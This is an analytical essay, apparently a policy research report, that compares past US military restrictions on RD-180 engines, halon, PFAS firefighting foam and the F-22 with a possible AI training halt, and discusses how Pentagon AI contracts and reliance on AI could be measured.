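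Congress kept widening the exception. The next year's act raised it to nine engines, and a spending law passed weeks later effectively suspended the limit for the rest of the fiscal year. *Senate Reaches Agreement on Russian RD-180 Engines* describes a June 2016 compromise that allowed 18 engines and let the Air Force award contracts for them through 2022. John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, had wanted nine engines and a 2019 cutoff. When Congress tightened sanctions on Russia in 2017, it explicitly kept the engine exceptions, as the U.S. Code's *Rule of construction* shows.

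In 2015, Defense Secretary Ash Carter and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had asked lawmakers to loosen the ban because the Pentagon needed the engine for guaranteed access to space (Fortune, 2015). They presumably said so because the ban threatened launches the Pentagon was already planning, whereas the AI slowdown proposed in September 2026 would have interrupted nothing.

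More than access to space was at stake. At a U.S. Senate hearing, McCain pointed out that ULA had a second rocket, the Delta IV, and argued that the Air Force could end its dependence at once by temporarily splitting its orders. But SpaceX, the only competitor, was certified for only four of the eight orbits that military satellites use, and Congress raised the limit to nine engines partly to keep two companies in the market. Local interests may have mattered too. McCain's main opponents were Senators Richard Shelby of Alabama, where ULA builds its rockets, and Dick Durbin of Illinois, where Boeing then had its headquarters.

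ULA planned to fly a replacement rocket, Vulcan, in late 2019, but its new engines came late. Because of the delay, one military satellite was moved from Vulcan back to an Atlas V in 2021, according to AmericaSpace's *Atlas V Completes its Final Space Force Mission* (2024). That satellite launched on July 30, 2024. Klotz's *Final NSSL Mission Flies On Atlas V, Fulfilling Decade-Old RD-180 Ban* reports that it was the last US national security payload to fly on an Atlas V, a decade after the first ban.

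Vulcan has since proved unreliable for the Space Force. SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026) reported the consequences of one booster problem in October, and on November 15 a Vulcan carrying commercial satellites failed ten minutes into its flight. According to Marcia Smith's *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails* (2026), only two of the rocket's five launches have gone as planned. The other options are also uncertain. Novelly's *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (2026) reports that SpaceX plans to scale down its Falcon 9, the rocket the military uses most, and that Blue Origin, the next company in line, lost a rocket on the launchpad in May.

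So the restriction hurt the military, and the people who had asked for more time had a reasonable argument. Continuing to rely on the RD-180 would also have been risky, because Russia stopped supplying rocket engines to the United States in March 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The episode also made the Pentagon more dependent on SpaceX, which now supplies the Grok models as well as rockets. A future government that wanted to halt SpaceX's AI training would be confronting the company that launches its spy satellites. Counting AI users or AI contracts would miss this dependence.

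### Halon in tanks and helicopters

Halon 1301 is a gas that stops fires and explosions in enclosed spaces. The Army uses it in the crew compartments of armored vehicles and around the engines of its Apache, Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters. The gas also damages the ozone layer. Countries agreed to limit such chemicals in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and a 1992 amendment moved the deadline for ending halon production up to January 1, 1994.

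The Pentagon did not need to keep any factory open, because it had prepared a stockpile. DENIX's *History of the Army ODS Reserve* (2020), published on the Pentagon's environmental website, describes how this worked:

1. The armed services decided which uses were "mission-critical", meaning that they directly affected combat. Fire protection in a tank qualified, but fire protection in a computer center did not, because civilian offices had the same need.
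2. Each service estimated how much halon it would need until it modified or retired the equipment.
3. The Defense Logistics Agency collected halon from federal sites that no longer needed it. Its reserve opened on the day production ended.
4. An Army office approves every request from an Army unit.

The Army's first estimates ran to 2020, but the need kept growing. In 1998 the managers of the Abrams tank, which has used up to 70 percent of the halon the Army issues each year, extended the tank's service life from 2020 to 2030. That left the reserve 400,000 pounds short, which suggests that the tank was using about 40,000 pounds a year:

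400,000 ÷ 10 = 40,000

The managers closed the gap by agreeing to replace the halon in the tank's engine compartment, which they had refused to do in 1997. A few years later, auditors advised the Army to give up 300,000 pounds of halon. Army officials refused, and the auditors withdrew the advice. After further extensions for tanks and helicopters, the Army now expects to need halon until 2050.

The stockpile made the treaty easy for the Army to accept, but it removed much of the pressure to switch to substitutes. Newer vehicles such as the Stryker use a substitute that combines another gas with baking soda. The Army considers refitting its Abrams and Bradley vehicles too expensive, and no available substitute meets the weight, volume and performance requirements of its older helicopters. The Army did switch where it was practical, and by 2007 it had converted its ambulances to a coolant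 that does less damage to the ozone layer.

Halon production ended in developed countries in 1994 and worldwide in 2010, according to Jensen Hughes, a fire-safety engineering company. Developing countries, including China, could therefore make halon legally for up to 16 years longer than the United States. There is no sign that the Pentagon objected, and it had little reason to, since Chinese production did not make the halon already in American tanks less effective.

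Regulators have since moved to protect the stock. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency, which enforces the US ban, demanded information from companies involved in destroying halon for carbon credits (International Fire and Safety Journal, 2025, *The carbon credit scheme that nearly erased Halon-1301 fire suppression agent stocks*). The agency called the gas essential for aviation, defense and energy.

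### Firefighting foam

Military firefighters long considered foam containing PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, the best way to put out burning jet fuel. The chemicals have turned up in drinking water around bases, and they may cause cancer and liver damage. GAO's *Firefighting Foam* found that the Pentagon used the foam in about 1,500 facilities and more than 6,800 vehicles and other mobile units. In the 2020 defense act, Congress told the Pentagon to stop using the foam on its installations after October 1, 2024. Ships were exempt, and the Pentagon could ask for two one-year waivers.

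The ban covered use of the foam, including what was already in the tanks, so the Pentagon needed a replacement. It did not announce one until September 2023, after nearly ten years of research, according to *Pentagon Likely to Continue Using PFAS-Based Firefighting Foam for 2 More Years* (2024). By June 2025 it had approved six replacements, as Rizzuto (2025) reported in *PFAS Firefighting Foam Needed for Another Year, Pentagon Says*.

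Switching to the new foam was still difficult after it was approved. Before an old truck can use it, someone has to drain and rinse the tank and dispose of the contaminated water. The crew then has to learn to use a foam that behaves differently. Some fire systems store their foam already mixed with water, and the new products could not be stored that way. GAO's early estimate put the cost of the whole transition at more than $2.1 billion, or roughly $250,000 for each facility and mobile unit.

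The Pentagon warned Congress in February 2024 that it would probably need both waivers. It then got more than the original law had offered. The defense bill that House and Senate negotiators released in December 2025 delayed the phaseout by two years, according to Frazin's *Defense Bill Delays Phaseout Of ‘Forever Chemicals’ In Firefighting Foam*. An Environmental Working Group analyst complained in Dayton Daily News' *Firefighting foam/PFAS use would be extended under new defense bill* that the bill would also let the military buy the foam again, which it had not been allowed to do since 2023. April Reese's *AFFF management enters new era after incineration pause lifted* reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon still had millions of gallons of foam and rinse water to remove.

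The delays are discouraging for anyone who hopes to shut down a service that the military uses, because they happened even though the people the ban protects are much easier to organize than those who would benefit from an AI halt. Many of them live beside a base, vote in its district and can have their water tested. Still, the delays fell well short of repeal, and the law made the Pentagon plan and pay for a transition with a deadline.

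### The F-22

The F-22 was a different kind of restriction because the customer wanted to end production. In April 2009, the Pentagon decided to stop at 187 aircraft. *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (O'Rourke), a July 2009 report for Congress, called the F-22 the world's most capable air-to-air combat aircraft. Critics thought the country needed between 250 and 380, according to Flying's *Senate Votes in Favor of Joint Strike Fighter Over F-22 Raptor*.

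The F-22 program had the kind of political protection that iron triangle theory describes. The Congressional Research Service (2008) collected estimates of its supplier base that ranged from 650 companies in 32 states to 1,150 companies in 46 states and Puerto Rico. Senators on the defense committee added $1.75 billion to keep the production line open. Defense Secretary Robert Gates lobbied hard against the addition, and the White House threatened a veto. On July 21, 2009, the full Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove the money. *The F-22 Program in Retrospect* (Watts, 2009) calls this vote the crucial moment. The defense act that became law in October contained no money for more F-22s.

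The F-22 program had suppliers in 46 states, but they could not save it when both the president and the defense secretary wanted to end it. That should make us cautious about predicting that a few AI companies, with most of their staff in one city, could block a halt that both officials supported. But ending the F-22 program was easier than a halt would be, because the Air Force kept the aircraft it had and was due to receive a successor, the F-35, a cheaper fighter for three of the armed services. Lockheed Martin was the main contractor for both, so it lost one program and kept a larger one. A government that halted training could try to reduce developers' losses in a similar way, for instance by paying them more to run and secure existing models.

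The F-22 had also flown no combat missions in Iraq or Afghanistan, so its value lay almost entirely in a possible future conflict with an advanced air force. Officials had accepted a limit on their best fighter because they thought they were far ahead, but China was closer than they believed. Gates expected China to have no comparable fighter by 2020, yet its J-20 first flew in January 2011, while Lockheed was still building F-22s, and entered service several years before 2020.

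The limit was meant to be reversible. The Air Force stored the tools from the closed assembly line (Gertler, 2013, *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program*) but never reopened the line.

### Substitutes, stocks and rivals

Each case resembles a different restriction on AI. The table compares them.

| Product | Closest AI restriction | Was a substitute ready? | Could the military use existing stock? | Were rivals bound? | How long did it take? |
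|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD-180 engine | Ban on one vendor | Partly | Yes, up to a limit | No | Almost 10 years |
| Halon | Training halt | Not for most equipment | Yes, for critical uses | Yes, though some had until 2010 | Six years to end production; use continues |
| PFAS foam | Service shutdown | Not until 2023 | Not after the deadline, except on ships | No | More than six years so far |
| F-22 | Training halt | Yes, the F-35 was in development | Yes | No | Six months to end orders |

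The availability of a substitute seems to explain most of the difference in speed, and it also helps to explain why replacing Anthropic's models took about seven months while replacing a rocket engine took a decade. Still, a substitute that passes its tests can be hard to install, as the foams were, or can fail later, as Vulcan did. A headquarters that has replaced Claude with ChatGPT may still run into similar problems.

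The military resisted restrictions less when it could keep using existing stock. The Army accepted the end of halon production for decades without seeking a general exemption, because existing stock kept its tanks protected. The foam ban would have taken away the foam already in fire trucks, so the Pentagon asked for an extension before the deadline.

Whether rivals faced the same restrictions mattered less than one might expect, but mainly because of what the products were for. Foam and halon are used to fight fires, which are no harder to put out when China has better equipment. Only the F-22's value depended heavily on what rivals built, and the United States already had another fighter in development.

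A training halt that bound only the United States would be difficult for three reasons: the product's value depends on what rivals have, those rivals would be free to continue, and no successor would be in development. None of the four cases combines all three, so none is an example of the US military accepting such a restriction, although the F-22 comes closest.

### How far the halon parallel goes

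The Montreal Protocol stopped the production of halon, but the Army kept filling its extinguishers with it. A training halt would similarly stop the production of new AI models, but the Pentagon could keep running the ones it had.

A training halt would be easier for the military than the restrictions on halon in one respect, because using a model doesn't deplete it. Every leak and every fire reduces the halon reserve, which is why the Army had to count it by the pound and argue with auditors. The Pentagon could run a model as many times as it wanted, provided that it had a copy and the right to keep it. Only the chips would wear out, and a halt agreement could allow replacements.

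But a model may lose its value sooner than halon, which will work as well in 2050 as it did in 1994. A frozen model that guards the Pentagon's networks would protect them less well once an enemy trained a better one. That concern probably also drew the National Security Agency to Mythos. In the formula, *g*, the value of further progress, was close to zero for halon and could be large for AI.

How quickly a frozen model became less useful would depend on its task. A model that summarizes maintenance reports would be about as useful in ten years, whatever China had built, but one that plans strikes against an enemy with its own planning software could fall behind within months. Much of the Pentagon's reported use is office work, so the comparison with halon may hold for most users but not for those whose work matters most in a war.

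Advance notice would also be riskier for a halt on AI training than it was for halon. The Army had more than six years between the Protocol and the end of production, and it used the time to save halon. AI developers with six years' notice could use it to train the most powerful models possible before the deadline. Unlike stored halon, a dangerous model could do harm before the halt began. A training halt would therefore need to start soon after governments agreed to it, which would leave the military little time to prepare.

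If rivals also stopped, the parallel would mostly hold again, because a frozen American model would face only frozen foreign ones. But a halt would preserve any lead that existed when it began. That should make it more acceptable to the Pentagon, as long as the United States was ahead, and less acceptable to China. Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol faced a related problem with poorer countries and gave them more time to comply. With AI, extra time would let the country that was behind catch up or overtake the leader, so the Pentagon would be unlikely to agree to it.

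## How should the contracts be measured and read?

Contract ceilings are easy to look up, but they are very weak evidence of whether the military could manage without a product. Better evidence comes from what happens when the military loses a model, such as which tasks stop and how long it takes to install a replacement. Most of that evidence is secret, or nobody has collected it.

### Weak and strong signs

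A sign of lock-in is useful only if it would look different in a military that could easily stop using AI. Contract ceilings aren't a useful sign, because the four developers that won agreements in June and July 2025 all had the same ceiling, but only Anthropic became hard to replace.

The table ranks the main signs, starting with the weakest.

| Sign | What it reveals | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
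| Announcement | The Pentagon and a company plan to work together | Press releases |
| Ceiling | The most the Pentagon could pay | Daily contract notices |
| User count | How many people have tried a tool | Speeches and testimony |
| Obligation | Money the Pentagon has legally committed | Federal spending databases |
| Production contract or budget line | A plan to keep the product for years | Databases, budget justification books |
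| Time to replace a model | How long it takes to recover from losing one vendor | Court records, audits, testimony |
| Task with no fallback | What would stop in a service shutdown | Audits, exercise reports and freedom-of-information releases, mostly secret or redacted |
| Legal exemption or order to supply | What the government will do to keep a product | Bills, laws, court records |

Obligations are better evidence than ceilings because officials who obligate money give up the chance to spend it on something else. A production contract is stronger evidence still, especially if a senior official has had to state in writing that it is essential to national security.

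A task has no fallback if the fastest method without a frontier model takes longer than the task allows. Suppose a staff has six hours to write the next day's flight schedule. It has a fallback if it can write the schedule by hand in four hours but not if it needs ten, though doubling the number of planners might restore one. An auditor could time the work done without the model, and would learn more from that than from counting logins.

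Strong signs can still mislead, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that the Pentagon cannot do without a certain developer, then learns that an official has threatened to compel the company to supply its model. If officials would make that threat in 30 percent of cases of real dependence and 5 percent of other cases, the chance of dependence rises to

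0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 86 percent

If officials often bluff, and would make the threat in 15 percent of the other cases, the chance is only 67 percent. A contract ceiling that is equally likely in both kinds of case leaves the chance at 50 percent.

The strongest signs also depend on the type of restriction. For a ban on one vendor, the time needed to replace its model matters. For a service shutdown, it matters which tasks have no fallback. For a training halt, the most revealing sign would be an exemption for training new military models.

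### Looking up OpenAI's contract

USAspending.gov leaves out other transaction agreements, so it may not show all the money the Pentagon has committed to OpenAI. The main alternative is the Federal Procurement Data System, but according to Poulson, its website began redirecting visitors in late February 2026 to SAM.gov, where they need an account to see the records. The commercial site HigherGov copies the records and is easier to use.

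HigherGov's entry for the June 2025 agreement, last updated on March 31, 2026, lists $2.0 million in obligations and a potential value of $1,999,999, and marks the agreement "100% Funded". The $200 million ceiling appears only in the text of the Pentagon's original announcement, which the entry reproduces. A researcher who used only the numeric fields would conclude that the Pentagon had already committed everything it ever planned to give OpenAI, while treating the announced ceiling as the amount committed would overstate the commitment a hundredfold. The entry also gives conflicting locations for the work, listing Las Vegas in one field and the Washington area in another.

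That agreement is only part of the total. HigherGov has a separate entry for OpenAI's agreement with Cyber Command, which brings the known obligations to about $5.5 million:

1,999,999 + 3,500,000 = 5,499,999

The Pentagon's daily notices generally cover awards of $7.5 million or more, so anyone relying on them would have missed the larger of the two obligations. The Cyber Command agreement was due to end on October 15, 2026, and it is not publicly known whether the command renewed it. A renewal would be better evidence of reliance than the original purchase, because the command would have known by then what it was paying for.

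The other developers' contracts are harder to track. HigherGov listed $1,999,998 in obligations for each of Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase in August 2025, and any later changes are unknown. A search for xAI would miss its award, which is almost certainly the one listed under AIQ Phase.

Some entries are false. Poulson reports that a security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, planted records of two fake $1 payments to OpenAI in official databases to expose a weakness, and that both were still there after he told the government. Lovelace said he could have entered any amount. Several years earlier, Poulson found a fake record in which Palantir paid $1 billion to itself. Anyone adding up these companies' government income should therefore check the large entries individually.

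### What the records leave out

Even a complete public budget would not identify payments to a developer. The Department of War attachment to the 2027 request has columns for the program, account, organization and budget line, but none for the supplier. Classified programs are even harder to trace. To choose AI purchases to audit, GAO could use public inventories for the civilian agencies but had to use a classified list of more than 200 AI activities for the Pentagon. GAO has also warned that using other transaction agreements instead of ordinary contracts risks reducing accountability and transparency.

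Usage terms can be just as hard to find. When eight companies, including OpenAI, agreed to supply classified networks in May 2026, The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an AI-first fighting force* reported only that the other seven had "presumably" accepted the same terms as OpenAI.

The military often gets AI models through a company other than the developer, such as Palantir, and the spending appears under that company's name. Microsoft's OpenAI-based cloud services were approved for the highest classification level months before OpenAI won its own Pentagon award, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Spending on those services would appear under Microsoft's name. Carahsoft, a reseller, told agencies in its *Grok Enterprise Offer to US Federal Government* to buy xAI's model through it.

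Cloud contracts are ambiguous even when the developer's name appears. HigherGov lists a $3.7 million order placed with Google in September 2025 under the Pentagon's shared cloud contract. That is nearly twice the obligation under Google's AI prototype agreement. The order could include Gemini or be entirely for storage and ordinary computing.

Searching for AI contracts by keyword has similar problems. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counted federal contracts whose descriptions contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". For September 2023 to March 2026, it found $7.2 billion in obligations and $91.8 billion in potential awards, so officials had committed only about 8 percent of the potential value. Nearly 99 percent of the potential awards were at the Pentagon. The method would find a contract for "AI platform training" but miss one that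 mentioned only Maven. It may soon miss much more, because President Trump has ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead.

Agencies can also acquire AI without ordering it. GAO found that the General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot the agency had not asked for. A military base that bought similar software could start using a language model under a contract that did not look like an AI contract.

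Tests of how well units work with and without AI would fill some of these gaps, but the Pentagon now has fewer people to run them. Heidy Khlaaf, in comments republished by the AI Now Institute, criticized the department for halving its operational testing office. The developers may not know how the military uses their models either. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. He said he did not know, The Intercept reported.

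### Why no dollar figure marks a point of no return

No spending figure marks the point at which halting AI becomes impossible. One reason is that spending depends on price as well as use. GSA (2025) announced that federal agencies could have Grok for 42 cents per organization, so a department with 100,000 staff would pay no more than an office with 50. GSA later said its AI agreements had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. Spending could jump if suppliers ended their discounts, without anyone becoming more reliant on AI. It could also fall while reliance grew, if competition drove prices down.

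Higher spending can make stopping easier. If the Pentagon pays for a second developer's model as a backup, it spends more but could then ban either company with less disruption. Under a dollar threshold, that purchase would count as a step toward lock-in.

Officials will also tolerate more harm from a shutdown when they think the danger is greater. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a service shutdown did 20 points of harm, and officials who valued its safety benefit at 10 points opposed it. If a serious accident convinced them that the benefit was worth 25 points, they would accept the shutdown even with the same contracts in force. A forecaster who had declared a point of no return before the accident would have been wrong.

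Congress has cut large sums from defense spending before. In a single vote in 2009, the Senate removed $1.75 billion for more F-22 fighters. That was more than twice the combined ceiling of the four 2025 AI agreements.

Spending is more useful for tracking one buyer's use of one product over time. If a command paid the same price per user for three years and its bill tripled, its use of the product almost certainly grew. The increase wouldn't show whether the command could stop using the product, but an auditor could use it to decide where to look.

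### The signs at three dates

The next table applies the ranking to July 2025, February 2026 and the latest date available for each sign. "None known" means no public evidence has appeared. Because so much is classified, that is weak evidence that the sign is absent.

| Sign | July 2025 | February 2026 | Latest available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced suppliers | Four developers | The same four; OpenAI and xAI also agree to classified use | Eight companies for classified networks (May 2026) |
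| Combined ceiling of the four 2025 agreements | $800 million | $800 million | No change reported |
| People who had used GenAI.mil | Not yet open | More than 1 million | 1.7 million (September 2026) |
| OpenAI's known obligations | $2.0 million | $5.5 million | $5.5 million (March 2026) |
| Known obligations to each of the other three | $2.0 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Production contract with a developer | None known | None known | None known |
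| Frontier models in classified use | Claude; use of OpenAI's through Microsoft unknown | Only Claude, according to officials | ChatGPT and Grok in Maven; others unconfirmed (September 2026) |
| Time to replace the main classified model | Unknown | Expected to take months | About seven months for Claude (October 2026); unknown for ChatGPT and Grok |
| Tasks with no fallback | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
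| Order compelling a developer to supply | None known | Threatened | None known |
| US legal exemption for military models | None known | None known | Unclear in the bills before Congress |

The weak signs near the top of the table mostly rise, but they don't by themselves show that the military is becoming steadily more locked in. The Pentagon went from one frontier model in classified use to at least two, so its dependence on any single vendor has probably fallen. The table doesn't show how much it depends on the technology itself, because the row that matters most for a service shutdown is unknown at every date.

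Some of the other entries are less certain than they look. Officials said in February 2026 that Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks, although Microsoft's OpenAI services had held top-secret approval since 2025. Perhaps few units had bought those services, or officials were counting only models they had deployed for combat work. If the services were in regular use, the Pentagon had a better fallback than officials admitted. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported that xAI had also made a deal for Grok to start operating on the classified cloud, but the deal doesn't show that Grok was ready to replace Claude.

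The seven months it took to replace Claude is the best measurement available, and litigation helped make it possible. The appeals court's opinion dates the removal order, which set a 180-day limit, to March 6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Without a public start date and deadline, outsiders would have had only officials' word that the move was quick. The figure covers more than Maven, since the Pentagon also used Anthropic's technology under a pilot agreement, separately from Palantir, to analyze imagery and other intelligence, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

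### What would count for or against the claim

More contracts would not settle whether military reliance makes a halt less likely, and neither would another speech about the race with China. The useful observations are those that connect officials' opposition to their own use of the models. Several would support the claim:

- A commander opposes one of the AI bills in Congress and names the operations that would stop. This would be more convincing if the commander had accepted similar limits before adopting the models.
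- Officials whose units rely heavily on AI oppose restrictions more strongly than officials who take the same view of China but hardly use it.
- The government forces a developer to keep supplying a model that the company wants to withdraw for safety reasons.
- The Pentagon asks Congress to exempt its suppliers from limits on training.

Other observations would count against it:

- The Pentagon accepts a training halt that lets deployed models run.
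- Heavy and light users oppose restrictions equally.
- A headquarters switches off its models for a week during an exercise, still does its work well enough, and its commander says so when Congress considers a shutdown.
- A command that is short of money cancels its AI software to save its flight hours.

A commander's warning that operations would be lost without the models would need checking, because officials also want to protect their budgets. Defense leaders gave a similar warning about Russian rocket engines in 2015, and it was partly right. An auditor could ask how long each operation would take without the models and whether the unit had ever tried doing it that way.

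If the Pentagon accepted a training halt, that would be strong evidence against the claim as it applies to training, especially if China remained free to continue. If China had stopped too, the Pentagon's acceptance would suggest that its main objection had been rivalry with China. Either way, the same officials might still fight a service shutdown.

Comparing heavy and light users is probably the most practical test. Commanders receive similar intelligence about China, so if their views on a shutdown vary with how much they use AI, reliance is a likely reason. But some may have adopted AI early because they already believed in it, so it would be better to question the same people before and after adoption. That is still possible, because in late September the Pentagon had not yet extended frontier models to its general secret and top-secret networks.

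Congress could collect the answers itself. Combatant commanders testify to the armed services committees nearly every year. The committees could ask each commander which tasks would stop if every frontier model went offline for 30 days, and when the staff last practiced working without the models. The details would have to stay secret, but the committees could publish the number of tasks.
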